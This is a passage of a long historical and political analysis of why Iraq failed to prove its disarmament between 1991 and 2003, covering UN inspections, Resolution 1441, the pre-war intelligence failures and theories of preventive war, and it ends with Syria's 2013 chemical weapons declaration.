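Iraq also had reasons not to confess that were unrelated to sanctions. It had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and senior officials talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials. The security services had carried out much of the secret destruction of 1991, and the leadership did not want to implicate them, so it could not give a convincing account of who had destroyed what. Several officials said independently that they had feared an attack if they admitted to weapons that nobody else knew about.

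The choice can be written as a rough formula. Iraq had reason to confess only if

(chance of relief after confessing − chance of relief after denying) × value of relief > cost of confessing

Suppose that sanctions relief was worth 100 to Saddam, that confessing would raise his chance of getting it from 10 to 15 per cent, and that the resulting exposure would do him 10 worth of harm. By confessing he would gain 5 on average and lose 10, so he would keep quiet even if he had no weapons left to protect.

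Iraq even hid evidence that would have helped its case. After 2003 the CIA found that Saddam had held back papers on how Iraq had used up and destroyed its missile propellant, which could have helped to settle a question in the material balance. According to Pauly, Iraq hid them because they would also have shown that it had made its own oxidiser, one of the propellant's ingredients, before 1991.

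Iraqi leaders argued about this bind in the first half of 1995, when UNSCOM confronted them with evidence of a biological programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit to it so that France and Russia, which favoured easing the sanctions, could argue Iraq's case in the Council. Kamel replied that Iraq had hidden its biological work inside its chemical declarations, so an admission would force inspectors to reopen every file and the sanctions would never end. The two sides compromised, and that July Iraq admitted to making biological agents but denied making weapons. Braut-Hegghammer calls this claim ridiculous, since weapons were the only reason to make the agents.

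A few weeks later Kamel defected. Because nobody in Baghdad knew how much he would reveal, the leadership ordered officials to release information to the UN without restrictions. The CIA later judged that releasing the papers from the chicken farm had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment had ended that year. At the time, though, the papers showed that Iraq had done more to put biological agents into weapons than the UN had suspected. Many governments reacted as Kamel had expected and concluded that Iraq must be hiding still more.

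This is good evidence that confessing in 1995 helped Iraq little. It is weaker evidence about what confessing in 1991 would have done, because a government that opens its files only after a defector has fled can expect less credit than one that volunteers them. The partial admission of July 1995 had not obviously hurt Iraq. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Council members talked of easing sanctions in the weeks before Kamel left. Saddam never explained the decision to hold back. After his capture, he told his American questioners that destroying weapons without the UN had been a mistake. When they asked whether failing to disclose everything had also been a mistake, he called it a very good question and did not answer.

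### Orders that staff did not follow

Even when Iraq's leadership decided to cooperate, its staff did not always do so. This is a principal-agent problem, in which the person who gives an order cannot fully watch or control the people meant to carry it out. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the problem was far worse in Iraq than outsiders realised at the time.

She gives several examples in her Oxford lecture. Ministers spent hours pleading with their own departments, explaining that the order to cooperate was genuine and that ignoring it would lead to war. Some officials still hid documents, including centrifuge designs of the kind the inspectors were looking for, and a few buried things in their gardens. Some hoped to sell what they had, and others were waiting for the government to fall. Staff were also afraid that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorised it. After years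 of orders to hide things, they could reasonably wonder whether the order to reveal them was a trap.

A ruler can set a country's strategy without knowing what every scientist has hidden. The Iraq Survey Group's report says that Saddam so dominated the government that its strategic intent was his alone, but also that subordinates acted on what they took to be implied orders, and that after 1991 he seems to have kept away from the details of working with the UN. Senior officials kept asking their own scientists to confirm that no banned work was going on, and Braut-Hegghammer thinks they asked because they could not be sure.

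Disobedience explains some of the missing papers but not the denials of 1991 to 1995, which were the leadership's policy. Disobedience also made the cheater's dilemma worse, because when inspectors found a document in an official's home, they could not tell whether he had taken it on his own initiative or was keeping it for the state.

### The assurance dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer's account focuses on the Iraqi government. Pauly thinks this puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement, because the United States also had to give Iraq reason to believe it would gain something by complying.

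A threat works only if the target believes that it can avoid the punishment by doing as it is told. In the book to which his Iraq chapter belongs, Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, defines the assurance dilemma as a trade-off: what a state does to make its threats more credible also makes it less credible that it will hold back if the target complies. He gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does, and all of them applied to Iraq:

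- The other side may have several demands, and go on punishing over the second after the target has met the first.
- Several states may be able to punish, so that satisfying one does not satisfy the others.
- A concession may reveal something new that brings further punishment.

Resolution 687 left the lifting of sanctions to the Council, where the United States had a veto. France and Russia wanted to lift sanctions bit by bit as Iraq complied, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In November 1993, after two years of objections, Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of its factories, hoping that the Council would lift sanctions at once, but it did not. The following October Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to pressure the Council into lifting them, then backed down.

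The recordings show Saddam and his advisers losing hope that sanctions would be lifted. In early 1995, when Aziz told him that inspectors had more questions about missiles, Saddam complained that they were looking for the key to a file that they had already closed. That winter one of his vice-presidents said that sanctions relief had become a political issue rather than a technical or legal one, and another thought it impossible while an American election was approaching. The political obstacle was real. Rolf Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM until 1997, later said that its strategy could work only if the Council would really lift sanctions from a disarmed Iraq, and that this was politically impossible for American leaders. A former head of policy planning at the State Department said that Congress would have attacked the administration if it had loosened sanctions much.

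In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, publicly called for a change of government in Iraq and said the United States did not agree that sanctions should be lifted if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it US policy to seek Saddam's overthrow. When President Clinton signed it, he said he looked forward to a government with democratic support that could bring Iraq back into normal international life.

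Iraq had stopped cooperating that August. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. At a meeting shortly before the final break, he said that within three years Iraq had carried out 95 per cent of what the UN asked, and that the last 5 per cent might take ten more years without bringing any result.

Pauly rates Washington's assurances as fairly credible to Iraq in 1991 but not very credible from 1996. His explanation is therefore weakest for the most damaging decisions. When Iraq destroyed its weapons and records in the summer of 1991, its leaders still expected sanctions to end soon. In a recording from that August, Saddam complains that he has given up everything and got "not even a piece of bread" in return. But Iraq was still denying that it had ever produced biological weapons, so he had hardly tested whether full compliance would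 bring sanctions relief. Braut-Hegghammer says she was surprised by how long Iraqi officials kept hoping for relief, and she thinks Albright's statement finally ended that hope.

Pauly also found that Iraq tended to admit things once inspectors showed that they already knew them, because the admission then revealed nothing new. Inspectors could use this to get answers. American officials called this pattern "cheat and retreat", and every admission made under pressure strengthened their belief that there was more to find.

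### Was Iraq bluffing to deter Iran?

The best-known explanation after the war was that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group in 2004, said in testimony reproduced by the Acronym Institute that Saddam himself had explained that he purposely gave an ambiguous impression to deter Iran. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer's team found that many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons.

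*Regime Strategic Intent* also concludes that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons after sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. He could have wanted the weapons back for that reason without pretending in the meantime that he still had them. Even the evidence that he wanted to rebuild them is indirect. The Group found no written plan, and inferred his intention from what his lieutenants understood him to want. Braut-Hegghammer found that when Iraqi scientists proposed new weapons work after 1998, officials turned them down because it would break UN resolutions.

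Pauly searched the captured records for evidence of the bluff and reports that he found nothing new. In the records, the advisers discuss how the United States and the Security Council will react. In the meeting shortly before inspectors left in 1998, Saddam worried that his own colleagues might think he was hiding weapons, and told them that Iraq had "not even one screw". That is a strange thing to tell them if he wanted everyone to stay in doubt, although he may have trusted them with a secret that he kept from his generals.

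The theory fits especially badly with Iraq's biological programme. To frighten a neighbour with a weapon, a government has to let the neighbour suspect that it exists, but until 1995 Iraq denied that it had ever produced biological agents or weapons. The theory is also older than the evidence now offered for it. In 1992, UN inspectors suggested to Washington and London that Iraq did not want to look weak to Iran. Braut-Hegghammer points out that some of the people who made that judgement were still involved when investigators reached the same conclusion after the war.

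None of this disproves what Saddam told his questioners. He may well have welcomed Iran's uncertainty, especially between 1998 and 2002, when no inspectors were in Iraq to dispel it. But he made the statement afterwards, as a prisoner, and had reason to make a disastrous policy sound deliberate.

### Inspectors and spies

From the beginning, Iraqi officials suspected that some inspectors were spies and that foreign intelligence services would use UN equipment to listen in on them. They were partly right. In January 1999 the Washington Post reported that the United States had acknowledged collecting intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM, and officials told the New York Times that it had used the UN team to plant spying devices. Iraq had been intercepting the inspectors' phone calls and faxes, and by early 1998 at the latest it had learned that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence.

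UNSCOM had a legitimate need for such help, since it could hardly find hidden sites without information from governments that had satellites and informants. It is much less clear how far those governments used the inspections to plan Saddam's removal. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) quotes an unnamed officer who claimed to have intercepted conversations in which Duelfer, then UNSCOM's deputy head, discussed that aim with senior US officials. Its writer, a fierce critic of Duelfer, says such discussions were frequent. The officer also claimed that after 1995 Iraq blocked inspectors only when it thought a visit directly threatened the president. This is thin evidence of what was said in private, but the claim about which visits Iraq blocked fits the course of the inspections.

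After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had concealed its weapons. The Special Republican Guard and other security units had been involved in the concealment, and they also protected Saddam. To find out where the missile parts had gone, inspectors therefore asked about guard units, barracks and palaces. Someone plotting a coup would want to know about these too, and the CIA was trying to organise one in those years. The National Security Archive (2012) published the CIA's review of its own mistakes. In a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*, the CIA acknowledges that analysts had thought too little about what "a paranoid dictatorship" would most want to protect.

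Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe a general obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easy to attack. If outsiders need more access to be convinced than the state can safely allow, no agreement will satisfy both. Coe and Vaynman count Iraq as such a case, and argue that it obstructed the most intrusive inspections to protect its security.

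Each time inspectors in Iraq uncovered a lie, they wanted more access before they would believe the next declaration. But as US officials spoke more openly of removing Saddam, he could safely allow less access. Even a truthful list of former weapons sites could serve as a target list for air strikes.

The trade-off explains why Iraq turned inspectors away from guard barracks. It explains the missing papers much less well, because an invoice for growth medium or a tally of the bombs dropped on Iran would not have helped anyone attack Iraq in 1998.

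### Which explanation fits which years

| Period | What Iraq did | What best explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1991 | Hid equipment and ordered more centrifuge work | Hope of keeping the programmes |
| Summer 1991 to August 1995 | Destroyed weapons in secret and admitted only what inspectors could prove | The cheater's dilemma |
| August 1995 to December 1998 | Released many papers, but restricted access to security sites and then ended cooperation | The assurance dilemma and fear of espionage |
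| 1999 to autumn 2002 | Kept inspectors out | The assurance dilemma, perhaps with some bluffing towards Iran |
| November 2002 to March 2003 | Opened its sites, but gave cautious and incomplete answers | The cheater's dilemma and disobedient staff |

The first row rests partly on the memoir of Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme. He recalled that Saddam ordered the work to resume immediately after the Gulf War, and that he himself at first saw the concealment as a way to save the programme for later. By 1993 he had decided that it was mostly a reaction to foreign pressure. The CIA had concluded in October 1991 that Iraq was hiding things to keep its options open, rather than because it feared revealing what it had done. That judgement was reasonable at the time, but the CIA did not seriously revisit it when Iraq's behaviour changed.

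Most of these explanations are compatible and could have influenced Saddam at the same time. In the formula above, past lies and hostile intentions in Washington both reduce the benefit of confessing, while fear of prosecution or of an air strike increases the perceived risk. The Iran theory is harder to combine with the cheater's dilemma. Iraq could not easily persuade the Security Council that it had no weapons while persuading Tehran that it did, because Iran could read the same declarations and inspection reports.

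Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, when its leaders had less reason than ever to expect a reward. Fear of invasion is probably enough to explain it. But Iraq was still reluctant to disclose everything. Early that year, officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut American and British claims. In correspondence that Braut-Hegghammer has read, they objected that publication would break non-proliferation treaties, expose their former suppliers and give away military details of their missiles, but none of them objected that it would reveal an active programme.

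In the December 2002 declaration, Iraqi officials left out some historical information they had declared before, because they feared someone would present it as a new violation. That could be why the table of growth-medium imports was missing. Blix may have been right that Iraq removed it deliberately, even though Iraq was not hiding anthrax. Officials also told staff never to mention nerve gas in communications, and outsiders took this for an attempt to remove evidence.

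In early 2003 Amer al-Saadi, Saddam's scientific adviser, proposed several ways to settle the remaining questions about the weapons destruction of 1991. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Blix thought they could have worked within months, perhaps weeks. Saadi no longer believed the proposals would prevent an invasion, and said Iraq was only trying not to strengthen the case for one.

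## How did missing proof become a case for war?

In March 2003 the United States and Britain justified invading Iraq mainly by its failure to comply with *Resolution 1441* (2002), which the UN Security Council had adopted unanimously four months earlier. The resolution gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to disarm and gave UN inspectors wider powers. It also treated gaps in Iraq's declaration as violations, whether or not Iraq still had any weapons.

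### The terms of Resolution 1441

A material breach is a violation serious enough to release the other side from an agreement. Here the agreement was the 1991 ceasefire, which depended on Iraq's disarmament. The US Justice Department had advised that if Iraq violated the Council's resolutions, the United States could use military force to enforce them.

The Council decided that Iraq was already in material breach because it had neither disarmed as required nor cooperated with inspectors. It gave Iraq thirty days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete" declaration of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, including work that Iraq called civilian. "False statements or omissions" in the declaration, and any failure to cooperate fully, would be a further material breach. The heads of UNMOVIC and the IAEA had to report any failure to the Council, which would meet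 at once to consider it. The Council recalled that it had repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

An honest official would have struggled to write such a declaration, because the resolution made no exception for lost records, small quantities or genuine ignorance. Suppose the army's records no longer showed what had happened to the 550 missing mustard shells. If he repeated the old explanation, inspectors would list the shells as unresolved for lack of evidence. If he wrote that nobody knew, he would be leaving out something the Council had demanded. If he guessed, he might be making a false statement.

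The Vice President's lawyer asked the Justice Department whether a faulty declaration alone would put Iraq in further breach. The resolution joined "false statements or omissions" to failure to cooperate with the word "and", so Iraq might have argued that it was not in further breach as long as it let the inspectors work. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), dated 7 December, John Yoo replied that either failure was sufficient. Otherwise, he argued, Iraq could submit a truthful declaration, then refuse to admit inspectors, and still not be in further breach. The United Nations press release on the vote supported his reading, stating that any false statement or omission would count.

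Yoo's reading of "and" is persuasive, but his office had not seen the declaration and did not consider how serious an omission had to be, so a single missing table could count as a breach. The office also repeated its earlier advice that the President could determine for himself whether Iraq was in breach, although under the resolution reports of a breach went to the Council "for assessment".

### The declaration of December 2002

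Iraq handed over its declaration, more than 12,000 pages with supporting documents, on 7 December, a day before the deadline. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) explains why the inspectors learned so little from it. The biological, chemical and missile parts were largely reworkings of earlier declarations, with the chemical and missile parts drawn from those of 1996. Most of the new material covered civilian biology and missile development since 1998. Iraq also explained more about what had happened to its precursors, but not enough to settle the matter.

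The IAEA had a similar reaction to the nuclear part. According to its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), that part matched what the agency already knew about the programme before 1991 and added nothing significant on the open questions. But it did give more information about a plant at Al Jesira that had processed uranium. The IAEA used this to revise its estimate of how much material had stayed in the plant's equipment, which reduced the amount it counted as lost.

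UNMOVIC wanted the same kind of help with chemical and biological weapons. It reported that most open questions remained unresolved because Iraq had not supplied documents, witnesses or physical evidence to support its account. In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix called this perhaps the most important problem inspectors faced. He accepted that Iraq might not always find it easy to provide evidence, but said that finding it was not the inspectors' job.

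The declaration by itself could not show whether Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Iraq might well have resubmitted the same old papers to conceal them, but it would also have had little new to declare if it had stopped making them in 1991. The United States and Britain nevertheless circulated a draft resolution stating that the declaration contained "false statements and omissions" and that Iraq had failed to comply, according to the text published by CBS News.

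### What the inspectors found

Inspections ran from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003, a little under sixteen weeks. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the totals:

| | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 731 | 237 |
| Sites | 411 | 148 |
| Sites never inspected before | 88 | 27 |

UNMOVIC had about 84 inspectors in Iraq at the end of February, and the IAEA had an average team of 14. Iraq almost always let them in promptly, including to presidential compounds and private houses, and UNMOVIC saw no convincing evidence that officials knew in advance where its teams were going. UNMOVIC took more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples. By late February it had screened three-quarters of them, and the results agreed with what Iraq had declared. The IAEA drove a vehicle carrying radiation detectors about 8,000 kilometres around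 the country.

The inspectors found very few banned weapons. In January, UNMOVIC found 12 empty chemical warheads for 122 mm rockets at a military storage site. Iraq set up a commission to look for more and reported four at another site, where inspectors found two more. According to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), the warheads seemed to date from before 1990. UNMOVIC also found a litre of a precursor for mustard agent, and began to destroy about 50 litres of mustard agent that inspectors had sealed in 1998.

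The inspectors' one substantial find was the Al Samoud 2, a missile that Iraq itself had declared. Iraq insisted that the missile was legal, but it had exceeded the 150-kilometre limit in test flights, and an international panel concluded that every version could do so. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and Iraq complied. By the time the inspectors left, they had watched the destruction of 50 of the 75 that Iraq had declared as deployed. The missile and the 380 engines imported for it violated the restrictions on Iraq, but they were unrelated to the missing chemical and biological agents.

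Interviews produced less than UNMOVIC had hoped. Inspectors asked to speak privately to 54 scientists but managed to interview only 14. Many scientists wanted an official in the room or a tape recorder running, presumably so they could later prove what they had said.

In February Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying the chemical weapons in 1991. Blix welcomed the list as real cooperation. But in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, on 7 March, he said of this and similar lists that if Iraq had such detailed information about who took part, surely it must also still have records of the quantities they destroyed. The list was useful evidence, but like the chicken-farm papers in 1995, it also gave inspectors another reason to think that Iraq was holding something back.

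### How the intelligence claims turned out

About a dozen governments passed information to UNMOVIC. Blix valued it, remembering that a government's tips had helped expose parts of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991. On 7 March he told the Council he would rather have twice as much high-quality information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

UNMOVIC and the IAEA tested several of the claims that governments had made:

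| Claim | What inspectors had found by March 2003 |
|---|---|
| A scientist was keeping weapons papers at home | Documents there, mainly on using lasers to enrich uranium; they described work from before 1991 |
| Trucks at a munitions depot were there to decontaminate chemical weapons before an inspection | Two satellite images taken weeks apart; the movements could have been routine |
| Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons | Mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment |
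| Iraq made or stored weapons underground | Nothing in the buildings searched, or at the places checked with ground-penetrating radar |
| Aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, to enrich uranium | No evidence of any use except copying a rocket |
| Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger | The documents behind the claim were forgeries |

At other sites named by intelligence agencies, UNMOVIC found no banned items and sometimes found conventional munitions. Blix thought these visits were useful because they showed that Iraq was moving conventional weapons around the country. Crates that an analyst saw being loaded onto trucks might therefore have held conventional shells.

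Each result disproved only a narrow claim. The IAEA said that forged papers about one purchase did not show that Iraq had never tried to buy uranium anywhere. But the informants had supposedly known where to look, so when inspectors found nothing prohibited at site after site, governments had reason to doubt their sources as well as Iraq. The later chapter on probability calculates how much doubt such results should cause.

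Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, chose their words with these limits in mind. On 14 February Blix cited the example of the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that the air force document had put in doubt. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said, but he did not rule it out. He said Iraq should hand them over if they existed, or present credible evidence that they did not. The IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme but had not had time to finish its assessment.

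Blix was just as careful on 7 March in assessing Iraq's cooperation. He said that Iraq had taken many more initiatives since the end of January and that some could be called "active" or even "proactive". But the Council had also demanded "immediate" cooperation, and he said that initiatives taken three to four months after the resolution did not meet that demand. Iraq could no longer correct this failure, although it could still make up for a missing document by finding it.

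### From "unaccounted for" to "still held"

The US intelligence agencies had reached a firmer conclusion before the inspectors returned. In their joint National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, they stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". They acknowledged having little specific information about the chemical stockpile, but judged that it was probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly as much as 500, much of it added in the past year. Blix's inspectors, by contrast, later reported that they did not know what had happened to tonnes of agent.

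In a speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, correctly described the 550 mustard shells, and the 6,500 bombs with their 1,000 tonnes of agent, as unaccounted for. He said the United States had evidence that these weapons had existed but none from Iraq that they had been destroyed. Later in the speech he went further, giving a "conservative estimate" that Iraq had a stockpile of 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent at the time.

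A gap in a material balance could not show that Iraq still had chemical weapons. For that, Powell needed evidence from after 1991. He offered satellite photographs, intercepted conversations and informants' reports, but inspectors were having trouble confirming the claims based on them.

UN inspectors made part of the same inference when they presumed that Iraqi anthrax had survived the summer of 1991. But they also said what Iraq could do to disprove this, and they were still looking. In his June *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix repeated that nobody was justified in concluding that something existed "just because it is unaccounted for". He also pointed out that neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC had made a significant find of weapons for many years. Iraq had either destroyed its weapons or hidden them very well.

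Three official inquiries later examined how intelligence agencies had become so sure. In the United States, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had relied heavily on satellite images of tanker trucks that they associated with moving chemical weapons. Their biological weapons judgements had relied on a defector code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile factories. The commission found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by assuming that Iraq had the weapons and looking for evidence that it did not.

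That assumption had some basis in experience. Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, reviewed Britain's intelligence in 2004. He found that analysts had tended to overreact to past mistakes, such as underestimating Iraq's nuclear work before 1991. Worst-case estimates had then lost their caveats and become the accepted view. He also found that the dossier the government published in September 2002 had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified.

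Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry reported in 2016 that British ministers had presented the threat with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify. It also found that neither intelligence assessors nor policy-makers had ever identified and examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons or programmes. This may be the most useful of the three findings, because once nobody was considering that explanation, every missing record looked like a sign of concealment.

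### Could war be rational without firm evidence?

The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014), and in their own summary of it, that governments may go to war over a suspected weapon without misjudging anything. They treat building a nuclear weapon as an investment whose costs come first and benefits later. In their account, the United States had limited time to act because it could no longer threaten to overthrow Saddam if Iraq acquired a bomb.

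If the United States could see everything Iraq did, there would be no war. It would threaten to attack if Iraq started a nuclear programme, Iraq would believe the threat and not start one, and the United States would have no reason to attack. This holds no matter how much the programme would have shifted the balance of power.

The arrangement fails when a programme can be hidden. If the United States attacked only when it had proof, Iraq might be tempted to build a bomb in secret. Iraq could promise not to, but the United States could not check that it was keeping the promise. The United States may then attack on suspicion, and some of the countries it attacks will have had no programme.

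A rough version of the calculation shows how little suspicion it can take. War looks worthwhile if

chance of a secret programme > cost of war now ÷ harm if the programme succeeds

Debs and Monteiro explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea, which really did have a nuclear weapons programme, by comparing the harm a war would do with the harm it would prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that officials expected a war with Iraq to do 1 unit of harm and a nuclear-armed Iraq to do 100. They would attack if they put the chance of a nuclear-armed Iraq above 1 per cent, so inspectors might reduce that estimate from 20 per cent to 2 per cent without changing the decision. North Korea could do enormous damage to South Korea with conventional artillery, so a war there might do 40 units of harm and prevent 50, which would raise the threshold to 80 per cent.

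Debs and Monteiro explain the war's timing by the attacks of 11 September 2001. Afterward, US officials had less trust in their intelligence agencies to warn them in time, and they worried that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists. Both made them more willing to act on weak evidence. Debs and Monteiro connect this willingness with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States should treat an unlikely but catastrophic threat as if it were certain.

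The theory can explain Washington's demand for incontrovertible proof, but it fits only part of the evidence. It concerns a nuclear bomb Iraq might build in the future, while most of what inspectors could not account for was old chemical and biological material. Mustard shells would have done little to protect Saddam from invasion. Inspectors understood the nuclear programme best. The IAEA found that Iraq's industry had deteriorated badly and that fewer than a third of its former centrifuge researchers still worked at the successor company. Debs and Monteiro call the inspection results ambiguous, but the results were more ambiguous about anthrax than about nuclear weapons.

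They also use "rational" in a limited sense. They say their theory cannot explain why the Bush administration thought a nuclear Iraq would be so damaging. It also does not show that officials estimated the cost of war sensibly. David Lake, the political scientist whose work they were answering, had argued that Washington failed to get good information about the cost and ignored evidence that Iraq's programmes had ended. In the example above, if the war cost 30 instead of 1, officials would have needed to be at least 30 per cent sure.

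### Would better proof have stopped the invasion?

Better information can prevent a war, according to the theory, but it would not have helped Iraq if Washington was already certain that the weapons existed. An official who is sure of that may take a clean inspection as proof that Iraq has hidden them well, or that the inspectors are not trying. Some evidence suggests that officials reacted this way. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's account of late 2002, in which some senior members of the administration "believed that Blix was a liar" and thought the inspections were likely to fail.

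Debs and Monteiro could answer that a government can act as if something were certain without believing it, and that a government trying to win votes for a war has reason to sound surer than it is. The October estimate is consistent with both points, since the agencies made a flat statement about Iraq's weapons while admitting how little they knew about the chemical stockpile.

The other objection is that Washington wanted to remove Saddam whether or not he had such weapons. Seeking his overthrow had been US policy since 1998. Some critics also point to a belief within the administration that a new government in Baghdad would help spread democracy across the Middle East. In July 2002 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, just back from Washington, told a meeting with Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that officials there now saw military action as inevitable, according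 to the minutes. On 17 March 2003 President Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country, a demand that Iraq could not have met by producing more documents about its weapons programmes.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The July minutes record one man's impression, four months before Resolution 1441. The Silberman–Robb commission found no case in which political pressure had made analysts change their judgements, although its mandate did not cover how policy-makers used the intelligence. Officials who wanted Saddam gone for other reasons may also have believed that he had the weapons.

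Better proof would have mattered more outside Washington. The United States wanted a second resolution authorising force, which needed nine votes in the Council and no veto. According to Tierney, the United States repeatedly tried to influence what UNMOVIC and the IAEA reported, and largely failed. Without a finding from the inspectors that Iraq was a direct threat, it could not win over enough members, and the draft never came to a vote. The British government based the legality of the war on Iraq's breach of its disarmament obligations. If Iraq had accounted for its anthrax and VX in February 2003, Blair would have found it much harder to take part, and the United States might have had to choose between waiting and invading with fewer allies.

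Iraq would have needed time to do that, even with the inspectors' help. On 7 March Blix estimated that resolving the key remaining tasks would "not take years, nor weeks, but months". The UN withdrew his inspectors eleven days later.

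## What did Syria declare in 2013, and what was confirmed in 2014?

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. They killed hundreds of civilians according to *UN Security Council agrees to rid Syria of chemical weapons* (UN News, 2013), and more than 1,400 people according to *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026). UN investigators concluded in September that chemical weapons had been used against civilians, including children, "on a relatively large scale". Western governments blamed President Assad's forces, and the United States threatened air strikes.

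Syria had until recently denied having chemical weapons. On 14 September 2013 it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and on the same day Russia and the United States' *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) set out a plan for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons. The two governments expected a full list of the weapons within a week and wanted everything gone by mid-2014. Both were still destroying the chemical weapons they had declared in the 1990s.

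### Nine months to disarm

The OPCW's members approved a decision to carry out the plan on 27 September. The decision, *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), gave Syria seven days to add exact quantities, munition types and coordinates to the list it had just handed over, and thirty days to submit a formal declaration. Inspectors had to start work by 1 October and visit every listed facility within thirty days of the decision.

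Syria also had to let inspectors into "any and all sites", which on paper came close to the access UN inspectors had in Iraq. But the thirty-day deadline applied only to sites on Syria's own list. Inspectors had to visit any other site that a member state named, unless the OPCW's Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or the parties settled the matter by consultation.

That evening the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which made the decision binding and gave inspectors the right to visit sites and question people. If Syria did not comply, the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) records that the ministers who voted for the resolution disagreed about what it meant. John Kerry, the US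 secretary of state, said that Assad's government bore the burden of meeting the terms and that non-compliance would lead to Chapter VII action. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that the resolution allowed no coercive measures and that violations must be "100 per cent proven".

In 2002 the Council had told Iraq that any omission from its declaration would be a further material breach. Syria had the same duty to list everything, but the Council would have to agree on any punishment, and Russia could veto it. A gap in a declaration can almost always be explained innocently, so it could hardly meet Lavrov's standard. In practice, governments that suspected Syria would have to prove that it was hiding something.

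### The declaration

Syria submitted its formal declaration on 23 October, four days early, after OPCW staff had helped its officials compile it. In its first monthly report, the OPCW summarised what Syria had disclosed:

- About 1,000 tonnes of "category one" chemicals, the most dangerous kind. Most were ingredients for binary weapons, in which soldiers make the agent by mixing two chemicals shortly before use.
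- About 290 tonnes of other chemicals, in "category two".
- About 1,230 unfilled munitions.
- 41 facilities at 23 sites: 18 plants for making agents or filling munitions, 12 stores, eight mobile filling units and three others.
- Two cylinders that Syria said it had found and did not own. Tests in June 2014 showed that they contained sarin.

Syria later amended the declaration, and the OPCW now counts 26 declared locations and 27 production facilities, including the mobile units. The OPCW's *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed* puts the declared chemicals at 1,328 tonnes.

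The declared stockpile was a third larger than outsiders had assumed, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*. This looked like candour, since a government trying to deceive would have had little reason to admit to more than anyone suspected. It also showed that the outside estimates were poor. In Iraq, a supplier's delivery records had given inspectors an independent starting figure for the imported missiles, but foreign governments clearly had nothing as reliable for Syria's chemicals.

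Syria also declared far more chemicals than its declared munitions seemed able to hold. The disputed Iraqi bombs would have held about 150 kilograms of agent each, and at that rate 1,230 bombs would hold less than 200 tonnes. Syria had declared about five times as much in category one alone. The mismatch was a reason to ask whether munitions were missing, but it did not prove that any were, because Syria's army might have kept chemicals in bulk and planned to obtain more bombs when it needed them.

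By 22 October inspectors had visited 37 of the 41 facilities on the list, and their findings matched Syria's information. By the thirty-day deadline they had reached 21 of the 23 sites, and fighting made the other two too dangerous to visit. Syria said it had abandoned both and moved their contents to sites that inspectors had seen, according to an AFP report in Rappler, *Syria chemical arms production equipment destroyed*. Syrian staff later filmed one of the two with sealed cameras that recorded the time and position. The other was outside government control, and by July 2014 nobody had inspected it.

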